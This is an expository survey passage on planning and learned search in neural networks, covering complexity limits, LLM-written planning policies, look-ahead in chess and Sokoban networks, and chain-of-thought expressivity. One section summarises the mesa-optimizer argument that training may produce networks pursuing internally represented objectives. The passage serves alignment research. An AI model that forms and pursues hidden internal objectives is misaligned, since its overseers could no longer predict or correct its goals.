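In other families, the action is just as hard to compute as the value. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds decision processes from 3SAT puzzles. A simple circuit can compute each step of these processes, but finding the optimal policy is NP-complete. Networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the model of such a process but, under the usual conjectures, not its optimal policy or its values.

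Zhu and colleagues also tested whether values are harder to approximate in practice. They used five tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which an agent balances a pendulum or moves a simulated body such as a four-legged "ant". After training an agent on each task, they trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to predict the next state, the immediate reward and the long-term value of an action. To make the errors comparable, they divided each squared error by the average square of the quantity being predicted. In all five tasks, the error was much larger for the value than for the next state or the reward. The result was the same for networks with one to three hidden layers and for two other ways of estimating the value.

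The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Nobody knows the exact values in these tasks, so the networks had to fit estimates, which contain errors. The next state also closely resembles the current one, so a network predicting it can get a low error largely by copying its input. The experiment makes it plausible that values are generally harder to approximate than the rules of a world, but it does not show that the required size grows exponentially.

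### One policy for a whole planning domain

In planning, a *domain* is a set of predicates and actions, such as those of the blocks world, and an *instance* adds particular objects, a starting state and a goal. A *general policy* solves every solvable instance of a domain, however many objects it has. The two-line blocks-world rule is a general policy for instances with fully specified goals.

A network can play this role only if its structure allows the input to grow. A *graph neural network* keeps a list of numbers for each object. In each round, it updates each object's list using the lists of objects that occur with it in a fact, such as A and B in "A is on B". It uses the same weights for all objects, so a network trained on five blocks also accepts five hundred. Simon Ståhlberg, Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner trained general policies of this kind without supervision in 2022 and with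 a form of reinforcement learning in 2023.

The number of rounds limits such a network much as the number of layers limits a circuit that computes parity. Suppose the lowest block of a tower is in the wrong place. The robot then has to start by removing the top block, so information about the lowest block has to reach the top. If the input only lists which block stands directly on which, this information moves up by one block per round. Ten rounds are enough for a tower of eleven blocks, but not for a tower of thirty, no matter how many examples the network was trained on. A designer can use more rounds for larger instances or add facts such as "A is somewhere above B" to the input.

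Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, studied this dependence for graph networks and transformers. They relate a network's computation to a search that works backwards from the goal and handles subgoals one after another. To put A on B, for example, the robot must first clear both blocks, and to clear A it must first remove whatever stands on it. From this, they derive three classes of planning problems, which differ in how the circuit's width and depth grow with the number of objects and the length of the plan. Their proofs construct circuits that solve these problems, but don't establish whether training will find such circuits.

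No structure helps if the domain is too hard. Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, point out that a general policy which chooses actions quickly, never searches and finishes in a polynomial number of steps can also be used to decide quickly whether a plan exists. If that question is NP-hard for a domain, no such policy solves all its solvable instances unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. The assumption that P ≠ NP is safer than the one behind Jonsson and Backstrom's theorem, because their theorem allows a separately prepared policy for every size, while a general policy has to serve all sizes.

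Drexler and colleagues apply this limit to both neural and rule-based policies. They also credit Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner with a related argument that no general policy for the blocks world produces shortest plans unless P = NP.

### Learned policies that mark where to search

Drexler and colleagues' own policies, published in October 2026, are short lists of rules written by a language model. Each policy has *registers*, which each hold an object, such as the next car to take onto a ferry, and *modes*, which record the current phase of the work. An ordinary rule must be safe for every object it could select, but the team added a *choose rule*, which requires only that one candidate works. A program called the scout follows the policy. At each choose rule it tries the candidates in turn, returning to the last choice when it gets stuck.

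Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares in a warehouse, illustrates the difference between an ordinary rule and a choose rule. The worker cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. If two boxes can be moved and only one push is safe, an ordinary rule that allows both is wrong, but a choose rule with the same two candidates is correct because the scout can try the other box if the first push fails.

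#### Peg Solitaire in five rules

In Peg Solitaire, a peg jumps over a neighboring peg into an empty position, and the peg that it jumped over leaves the board. The player has to finish with a single peg in a given position. The learned policy repeats the first four of these steps and takes the fifth when two pegs are left:

1. Choose a peg that can jump.
2. Choose where it lands.
3. Make the jump.
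4. End the move.
5. Make the final jump onto the required position.

Steps 1 and 2 are choose rules. A rule that picked only safe jumps would have to determine whether the remaining pegs still allow a solution, which is the hard part of the puzzle. The policy is tiny because it leaves that part to the search.

Before using a policy, the designers need to know that it cannot loop forever. For each possible loop, a checking program looks for a quantity that at least one rule in the loop reduces and none increases. In Peg Solitaire, that quantity is the number of pegs. Drexler and colleagues prove that any policy that passes this check has only short runs. No combination of the mode and the values of the policy's numerical and yes-or-no features can occur twice in one run, and the number of combinations is polynomial in the number of objects. In Peg Solitaire, the peg count minus two takes at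 most 32 values and the policy has five modes, so a run can pass through at most 5 × 32 = 160 combinations.

The scout only has to remember its current run, so it needs polynomial memory, while planners that store every state they generate may need exponential memory. But the scout can be slow, because if a run contains k choices with up to B candidates each, it may have to try about Bᵏ sequences. In a 3SAT world, for instance, a policy could choose true or false for each variable and then tick off the clauses. This policy is small, so the theorem implies that the search must be slow. With fifty variables, the scout would have to remember fifty choices but might have to try 2⁵⁰ combinations.

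#### How the policies performed

Two agents based on the language model GPT-6 Astra developed the policies. One wrote a policy and revised it whenever a check failed, and the other proposed new tasks on which the policy might fail. This cost between one and four dollars for most domains, but a policy for Sokoban cost 73 dollars. The policies had choose rules in domains where it is hard to tell whether a plan exists, such as Sokoban and the card game Freecell, but none in easier domains such as the blocks world.

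Drexler and colleagues tested the policies on 1,890 tasks from two collections and compared them with three established planners, LAMA, BFWS and Levitron. Each task had a limit of 30 minutes and about 8 gigabytes of memory. The table adds up their results according to whether the learned policy used choose rules:

| Domains | Tasks | Learned policies | LAMA | BFWS | Levitron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
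| Without choose rules | 1,500 | 1,486 | 1,034 | 867 | 1,117 |
| With choose rules | 390 | 223 | 234 | 247 | 281 |
| All | 1,890 | 1,709 | 1,268 | 1,114 | 1,398 |

The learned policies solved the most tasks overall, but their entire advantage came from domains where they did not search. In the domains with choose rules, each of the three planners solved more tasks than the policies did. The policies did especially badly in one of the two sets of Sokoban tasks, where they solved 3 of 30 and Levitron solved 27, and in Nomystery, a transport problem with limited fuel, where they solved 1 and Levitron solved 22. In Snake, however, the policy solved 23 of 30 tasks, more than any of the planners. Some of its successful runs contained thousands of choices with several candidates each. Trying all the combinations would have been impossible, so the first candidates must usually have been good enough.

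The scout solved most tasks within one second and 100 megabytes, and never used more than 1.4 gigabytes. When it stored the choice points it had explored, it solved 17 more tasks with little extra memory, but its memory use was no longer guaranteed to be polynomial. The comparison leaves out the time spent developing the policies, which ranged from a few minutes to 11 hours per domain. The planners needed no such preparation and work in any domain.

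The result is impressive as a test of generalization in size. Outside Sokoban and Nomystery, no training task had more than 65 objects, while the test tasks had up to 19,615. But the checks guarantee success only on the training tasks. In the Grid domain, the policy solved all 239 tasks on which the checking program had verified it, but only 16 of the 30 test tasks.

The guarantee of short runs also excludes some domains in which each move is easy to compute. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, the shortest solution for d disks takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves. No policy that passes the termination check can solve this puzzle for every d, because its runs are too short. Yet a simple procedure quickly computes the next move from any arrangement, so a small, fast and complete policy exists, although it has to make exponentially many decisions.

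### Chess positions of a new kind

A new state may be one that the source of the training data could have produced but didn't, such as another random arrangement of twenty blocks, or one that the source could never have produced. Tests usually measure generalization to the first kind. For example, most boards in the ChessBench test games were missing from the training data, but they came from the same website and the same sort of games.

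In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move, then tested it on a kind of position it had not seen in training. They had first removed about 2.5 million boards from the ChessBench training data. These boards had more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops of one player on squares of the same color. Both can arise in real games when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. The program did not restrict the transformer to legal moves.

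| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test boards | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-colored bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game boards with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game boards with same-colored bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

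Chess960 follows the normal rules of chess, but the pieces on the back row start in a random order. The artificial boards in the last row also had two to four white rooks, which restricted the black king.

The network followed the rules of chess in most positions of every kind, so it had learned more than a list of familiar boards. In the unusual puzzles, its only illegal moves were four that moved a pinned piece and exposed the king, although 342 of the puzzles gave it a chance to make that mistake. The quality of its moves was much less consistent. On the boards with many knights, nine out of ten moves were legal, but almost none were Stockfish's choice.

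The percentages in the last column are not fully comparable, because some positions have many good moves and others only one. A Chess960 starting position has at most 20 legal moves, or 12 excluding single-square pawn moves. Mészáros and colleagues report that neither the network nor Stockfish ever made a single-square pawn move. Choosing at random among the other 12 would match Stockfish's first choice about 8 percent of the time, so the network's 22.7 percent is a real but modest improvement over chance. The network's move was among Stockfish's ten best 88.8 percent of the time, which is only slightly better than the roughly 83 percent expected from random choice among the same 12 moves.

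Small error rates also add up over a game. In complete games, 99.92 percent of the network's moves were legal in standard chess, 99.36 percent in Chess960 and 95.96 percent in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no other pieces. If the errors were independent, the network would have about a 97 percent chance of playing forty legal moves in a row in standard chess, 77 percent in Chess960 and 19 percent in Horde.

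Mészáros and colleagues also held tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess, the network finished 115 rating points ahead of Stockfish at level 2, an expected score of 66 percent. In Chess960, it finished 124 points behind the same opponent, an expected score of 33 percent. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game, so the unfamiliar opening cannot fully explain the weaker result.

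On the website Lichess, by contrast, the network's ratings were almost equal, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so they too play worse in Chess960, while Stockfish searches in the same way in both variants. If so, the Lichess ratings don't show the network's drop because its human opponents also got weaker. The two variants also have different players and separate ratings. The tournaments are better evidence that the network was weaker in Chess960, because it faced the same opponents in both variants. However, a network rated 1550 is not a strong player, and the results may not carry over to better networks.

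*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines the 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. It uses *probes*, simple classifiers that try to detect a feature of the position, such as control of the center, from the network's internal numbers. The probes were less accurate on 240 Chess960 positions than on standard chess. The paper's summary gives the drop as 10 to 20 percent, but the detailed results show losses of 1 to 12 percentage points, averaging about 8. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. That is possible, but the probes were trained only on standard positions, so part of the loss may come from the probes rather than the network. Lomasov and colleagues also describe a collapse in playing strength on Chess960, but they report no games that measure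 it.

Horde changes the goal as well as the position. White has no king to checkmate, so Black must capture every pawn. The network receives only the board, not the goal, and it learned from games in which checkmate wins. It still won 45 of 250 games as Black against weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a program adapted to such variants. This is probably because capturing pieces usually helps in ordinary chess too. As White, with the usual goal of checkmate but an army unlike any in its training data, it won 31 of 250. It finished last in the tournament.

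## Whether a trained network searches internally

The chess networks described above can find a long checkmate in one forward pass, with no search program around them. The move alone does not reveal how a network arrived at it, because three different computations could produce the same output:

- a *recalled association*: training included the same position, or one very like it, and the network gives the answer that went with it;
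- a *rule of thumb*: the network responds to features of the current position that usually accompany a good move, without representing what happens afterwards;
- *look-ahead*: the network represents later moves or states, and these representations affect its choice.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which White moves a knight to g6. Black can only capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network might play the knight move because this position was in its training data. It might have learned that such sacrifices tend to work when the enemy king has no escape and a rook is nearby. Or it might represent the checkmate on h4 and favor the knight move because of it.

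*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. Under this definition, a network that represents only one line of play and makes the first move of that line is looking ahead but not searching.

Researchers can look for evidence of internal search in three ways. They can train a probe to read a later move from the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes for a particular input. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. They can also alter the representation of a later move. If the present move then changes in the expected way, the network does use that information. Finally, if a network can run extra steps before it acts, they can check whether its play improves,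 which should not happen if it is only recalling an answer.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela Chess Zero network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps a list of numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, and in every layer, components called attention heads move information between squares.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses chess positions in which simple rules of thumb would probably fail. From 900,000 puzzles, the paper removes those that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that the stronger one could not, leaving about 22,500. For each puzzle, it makes a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affects the stronger network's choice but barely affects the weaker one's. It then runs the stronger network on the original board, but replaces the activations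 for one square in one layer with those from the changed board. This method, *activation patching*, measures how much the choice depends on what the network stores at that square in that layer.

The square where the player's next piece would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 had an average effect large enough to lower the right move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. Excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect that would lower that probability only to about 37 percent.

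One attention head often carried information from this future square back to the landing square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues set that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to below 18 percent. Zeroing the same head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

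Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that would land on the future landing square and blocked the information those heads carried from that square. This made the right move much less likely in 60 percent of these puzzles. A probe also identified the future landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

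A rule of thumb such as "a rook can reach the file of a trapped king" could explain some of this, because it would also make h4 important without representing a sequence of moves. The choice of puzzles makes very simple rules unlikely, and the experiment with the piece heads suggests that the network uses the consequences of the later move. But many patterns that each link two squares could produce similar results in these tests. Jenner and colleagues also found no comparable role for the square of the opponent's reply, and they are unsure why.

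The selection of puzzles also limits the result. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent in the original collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this feature. Jenner and colleagues make no claim about ordinary positions and did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

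*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis and found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. The paper also reports evidence that the network considers several possible move sequences, which would make its computation more like search.

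### Solutions that do not reach the output

Even a correct look-ahead computation may not determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the same network's activations after each layer into move probabilities, skipping the later layers. Playing from these probabilities, the network had a rating of about 1000 after six layers, 1117 after twelve, 1670 after fourteen and 2268 after all fifteen.

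In some puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles* and collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles selected by similar rules. Their tests for look-ahead gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. The probe identified the player's next move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles, and cutting the single connection again had an outsized effect.

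The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 percent the network chose a quiet move instead. In 97 percent of cases, the network's own value output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose. The training target does not explain these errors, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these positions, an average of 93 percent of its visits went to the winning move.

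They attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they shifted the activations near the end of the network in a direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led the network to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved. Random shifts helped far less.

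The recovery rate does not show how many of these puzzles the network had solved by look-ahead. The shift also produced the right answer in 34 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than restore solutions the network had already found. More than three quarters of the winning moves in the forgotten puzzles are checks, so a general push toward aggressive moves would find some of them anyway. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety suppresses winning moves. Sandmann and colleagues do not explain how the network implements this preference, and they intervened on only one network.

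### Tracing a stronger network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined BT4, a stronger Leela network. They trained substitute layers that approximate the original ones using *features*. These are numbers that are mostly zero and often have a recognizable meaning, such as "an opposing rook defends this square". They then removed features one at a time, measured the effect on a move's probability and on later features, and drew a graph of the strongest influences.

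In their main example, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, lower than the 35.8 percent it gave a pawn capture. The feature for squares that Black's rook defends was inactive on h7. When Lin and colleagues switched it on there, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 percent, so the network had been using the fact that the rook did not defend the pawn. Unexpectedly, removing the feature that detects a white pawn on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6 percent, although that pawn plays no part in it.

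A program that simulated the queen's capture and then checked Black's legal replies would not depend on the g2 pawn in this way. At least in this position, the network seems to add up signs of danger and opportunity.

Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7 percent of their combined features, and just 1.6 percent when the network strongly favored one move. They describe this as parallel reasoning about the candidates. But BT4 computes each move's score from the squares where the move begins and ends, so the separation partly reflects the network's design. A network using rules of thumb could also score moves separately. To be evidence of search, the graphs would have to show that the network reaches each score by evaluating the positions that follow.

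One of the graphs does show look-ahead, for the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook checkmate on h4. Features for a rook attack on h4 influence the network's representation of g6, which in turn influences the score of the knight move. This supports the earlier finding and gives more detail, but it is a single case. The substitute layers also account for only part of the variation in the original layers' outputs (more than 60 percent), so a graph may leave out some of the computation.

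BT4's results on checkmate puzzles do not show whether it searches internally. It solved 99.6 percent of mate-in-one puzzles, 97.0 percent of mate-in-two, 89.0 percent of mate-in-three, 77.6 percent of mate-in-four and 70.7 percent of mate-in-five. A limit on how far the network looks ahead would produce a decline like this, but so would rules of thumb that become less reliable in longer combinations.

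If a network worked through one move after another in successive layers, longer checkmates should rely on deeper layers. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, ran a related test on Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a player's rating as an input, so the same weights can imitate weak and strong players. Litman disabled each of its 128 attention heads in turn and calculated the average depth of the influential ones. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average deeper for every type of move, by 0.88 layers for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. But the shifts for checkmates in one, two and three moves did not increase with length, which counts slightly against look-ahead that proceeds layer by layer. However, Litman measured how depth changes with the rating, not the depth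 each puzzle needs.

### Extra steps before the first push in Sokoban

A chess network of this kind starts afresh with every position, whereas a *recurrent* network carries activations from one step to the next and can continue an earlier computation. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained recurrent networks to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by reinforcement learning alone. The networks had no planner to imitate and no built-in program for predicting the results of a move. The version that performed best overall runs three layers three times for each move, and each layer stores activations for every square of the puzzle.

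This network solved 99 percent of new four-box levels like those it had trained on. With seven boxes, its success rate fell by only 3.5 percent. Guez and colleagues also made trained networks of this type stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the success rate by about 5 percent on levels of medium difficulty, but did not help a simpler recurrent network.

Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by a network's behavior: generalizing to new situations, learning from little data and making use of extra computing time. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that reproduces a planner's answers almost perfectly. Their tests make pure recall very unlikely but do not show what the network computes during the extra steps.

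Later teams examined the activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues confirmed that a trained network solved more medium and hard levels with up to five extra steps. They also found representations of future moves and altered them in 200 small levels built for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the three-layer network and tested similar representations on difficult standard levels.

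Their copy has 1.29 million parameters, or about 41 million bits at 32 bits each. It trained on 900,000 levels with a median solution of 30 steps. Since each step goes in one of four directions, a plain list of the solutions would take roughly 54 million bits, not counting the levels needed to look them up. The network therefore has no room for such a list, which would not help in new levels anyway.

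The probes show why reading activations is not enough. The table's prediction score is an F1 score, which penalizes both missed events and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect result. The last column shows how often changing the representation changed the play to match.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Play changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
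| Direction in which the worker will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

All four kinds of information can be read from the network to some degree, but only the box directions strongly affect what it does. The effect rose to 82.5 percent when Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. The same probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with about 90 percent accuracy. On this evidence, the network represents a plan and uses it.

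Six extra steps also made the represented plan longer and more accurate, and raised the success rate by 4.7 percent. Without the extra steps, the network failed some levels that it otherwise solved, and in those levels it pushed the first box to its target about four steps too early. Such a push can be irreversible, so a short delay can help.

The network also learned to create such delays itself. It sometimes sends the worker around in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps. Its plan changes faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the worker idle for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the worker then followed the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.

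Training deducts 0.1 points per step, so a six-step delay loses 0.6 points. Finishing a level adds 10 points, plus 1 for the last box. Delaying in every level would improve the average score only if it raised the success rate by more than about 5.5 percentage points, which is slightly more than the average gain. Delaying only where an early mistake is likely can be much more worthwhile, which may be why the network learned to circle in some levels and not in others.

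Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the network searches by comparing the values of different plans. A probe for the value of each plan failed, and the benefit of extra steps was unrelated to the number of states that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They express low confidence in this result because the network could be comparing plans in a way their tests missed.

Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network's output to larger levels and tested the network on long zigzag corridors. It solved those up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 onward, no matter how many extra steps it received.

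A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that the network builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the goals. The weights that extend a path encode how each action changes a position, so they contain part of a model of the game. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another path can take its place. In conventional planning, this is called backtracking. This network is the clearest case here of one that learned something like a planning algorithm, though the explanation covers only part of the network.

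### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces text one piece at a time, but it can represent a later word before it writes the words that lead to it. Jenner and colleagues mention 2023 work by Koyena Pal and others, who partly decoded upcoming words from a model's activations. Those experiments did not focus on whether representing a later word affects which word the model writes next.

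In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. They gave it a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green".

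The chosen word therefore affects the words before it, as a goal affects the steps of a plan. Two candidate words are also active at the same time, which resembles the start of a search. But the experiment does not show that the model drafted a line for each word internally and compared the results. The model could have produced the rhymes by association and then written toward the strongest one.

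### The argument from compactness

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a general reason to expect learned search in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Some tasks need a different response in so many situations that a list of responses would be very long.
2. A procedure that searches for a good response can be much shorter than the list.
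3. Training tends to favor simpler solutions over more complicated ones.
4. The network is large enough, and runs for long enough, to carry out the search.

If all four hold, training may produce a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* if it looks for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it.

The results about universal plans support the premises about length, but a short procedure does not have to be a search. A network that learned the two-line rule for the blocks world would not need to search. The argument is strongest for tasks where no short rule performs well enough.

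The preference for simplicity is harder to assess. A network has the same number of weights whether it uses them for one procedure or for a million small patterns, so ordinary training does not directly penalize a long list of patterns if the weights can hold it. Success on new levels and positions shows that the network learned regularities, but these could be rules of thumb. Leela's network also contains both look-ahead and a preference for safe moves that sometimes overrides it, so training did not produce a single compact algorithm.

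Depth and speed are the greatest obstacles to search in a single forward pass. With about thirty legal moves per position, there are roughly 27,000 sequences of three moves, counting both players' moves. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied passes 64 lists of 768 numbers, or 49,152 numbers, from one layer to the next. That is fewer than two numbers per sequence, so the network can hardly keep a separate evaluation of every resulting position. It could follow a few promising lines, and the evidence fits this much better than it fits an exhaustive search. The limits on small, fast policies in hard families of planning problems also apply to learned search.

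Hubinger and colleagues recognized that a preference for fast computation works against learned search. Recurrence makes search more feasible because the network can reuse the same weights for many rounds. The Sokoban network performs nine layers of computation per step, so six idle steps add 54 layers without adding any weights. Training favored these delays despite the penalty for extra steps. The ability to take extra time probably helps explain why the best evidence for a learned planning procedure comes from this network.

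### Many local heuristics

The rival view is that networks mostly combine many local heuristics, each useful in a limited range of cases. Jenner and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that deep networks often add up the results of many shallow computations. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and others in which language models solved arithmetic problems with a collection of heuristics, although a general method exists.

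Some of the chess evidence fits this view well. In one puzzle, Leela's early layers favored greedy captures, the ninth layer favored a check, and only the final output favored the winning sacrifice. The influence of the irrelevant pawn in BT4 also looks like one heuristic interfering with another. A network that works this way could play most positions well and still miss an immediate checkmate.

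Heuristics and look-ahead can also be parts of the same computation. A head that marks every square a rook can reach applies a simple local rule, but this becomes part of look-ahead when the network applies it to a square the rook has not yet reached. In the Sokoban network, each extension of a path is a local operation, and repeating it produces a plan. Heuristics alone do not easily explain why changing the network's representation of a box's path changes later pushes, or why the plan improves while the worker stands still. A mixture of heuristics and selective look-ahead is the more plausible account of the chess networks. Researchers have not yet shown that one forward pass generates competing lines, evaluates where each leads and chooses between them on that basis.

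## Language-model agents: direct answers, step-by-step reasoning and saved plans

A language-model agent can spread its search over several forward passes by writing down intermediate results, reading them back as part of its input and continuing from there. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. A *reasoning model* is a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

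If the agent names its next action at once, the answer works like a stored response, because most of the computation behind it took place during training. If the agent writes out its reasoning first, it deliberates at run time and needs one forward pass for every *token* (a word or part of a word). It can also translate the situation into a planner's input language and run the planner. The planner then computes the plan, and the model only has to describe the problem correctly.

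Direct answers and written reasoning overlap. A model that writes a forty-move plan without writing out any reasoning first still runs at least forty times, and each move can depend on the ones before it, so the plan itself serves as a chain of thought. Strictly speaking, only an agent that gives one action at a time answers directly.

### What one forward pass can compute

Theorists describe a transformer that answers directly as a shallow threshold circuit. Such a circuit has polynomial size, a fixed number of layers, and AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The problems these circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought place them in TC⁰.

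Majority gates can count, so shallow circuits that include them can easily compute parity, which is hard for shallow circuits of only AND and OR gates. Changes whose order matters are harder to track. If someone turns a dial with sixty positions a hundred times, the final position depends only on the sum of the turns, and a shallow circuit can add them all at once. A dodecahedron, a solid with twelve equal faces, also has sixty orientations, but tipping it forward and then sideways gives a different result from tipping it sideways and then forward. A circuit can combine the rotations pair by pair, as it can for parity, but the number of rounds grows with the number of rotations. Most theorists believe that no circuit in TC⁰ can avoid this growth, though nobody has proved it.

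Planning involves the same kind of work. To find out where a sequence of moves leads, a planner has to track how each move changes the state, and the order of the moves usually matters.

### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer's gain from writing intermediate tokens depends on how the number of those tokens grows with the input length, n.

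| Written steps | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most slightly more, still only problems that need very little memory |
| proportional to n | follow any machine with a fixed number of states, such as the rotating solid |
| proportional to n² | decide whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems that an ordinary program solves in polynomial time |

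Their proof makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records what the machine wrote, which way it moved and what internal state it entered. For the next step, the network needs the symbol last written at the machine's current position, which may be thousands of tokens back. It can find the position by adding up the recorded movements. But the part of a transformer that looks back over the text computes averages, not sums, so after i steps the position q appears as q/i, and the same position looks different at different times. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by taking the four numbers

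q/i, 1/i, −q/i, −1/i

and rescaling the list to length 1. The factor 1/i cancels, so equal positions always give equal lists, and the network can find the right earlier token by comparing them.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealized transformer, but training may not find them. An ordinary program can reproduce t written steps on an input of length n in time that grows roughly like t² + n², so a chain of polynomial length can solve only problems that are solvable in polynomial time.

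An agent that reasons for a polynomial number of steps is therefore still a small and fast policy. If the conjecture that Jonsson and Backstrom's theorem relies on is true, such an agent cannot succeed in every solvable 3SAT world.

Finding a path from a starting state to a goal is planning, but the path-finding row of the table applies only when the input lists every state and move, and that list soon becomes too long to write out. Longer reasoning still helps with puzzles of a given size. If a model needs ten tokens to test one setting of the variables in a 3SAT puzzle, a budget of 64,000 tokens covers all 4,096 settings of twelve variables, but not the 8,192 settings of thirteen. A cleverer search would handle more variables with the same budget.

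Measured gains from reasoning have also required a lot of computation. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) notes that OpenAI plotted the accuracy of o1, an early reasoning model, against the logarithm of its computing time. The plot is a straight line, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the computing time required. Refined methods can also need exponentially more computation, so this alone does not make o1 a brute-force method.

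### The same models without their reasoning

If written reasoning helps a model reach its answer, replacing that reasoning with other text should lower the model's accuracy. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task*. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. When an experimenter replaces the reasoning with text that does not depend on it, such as filler tokens, only a fixed number of forward passes contribute to the answer, so accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. Longer filler does not help, because the network processes the extra positions in parallel.

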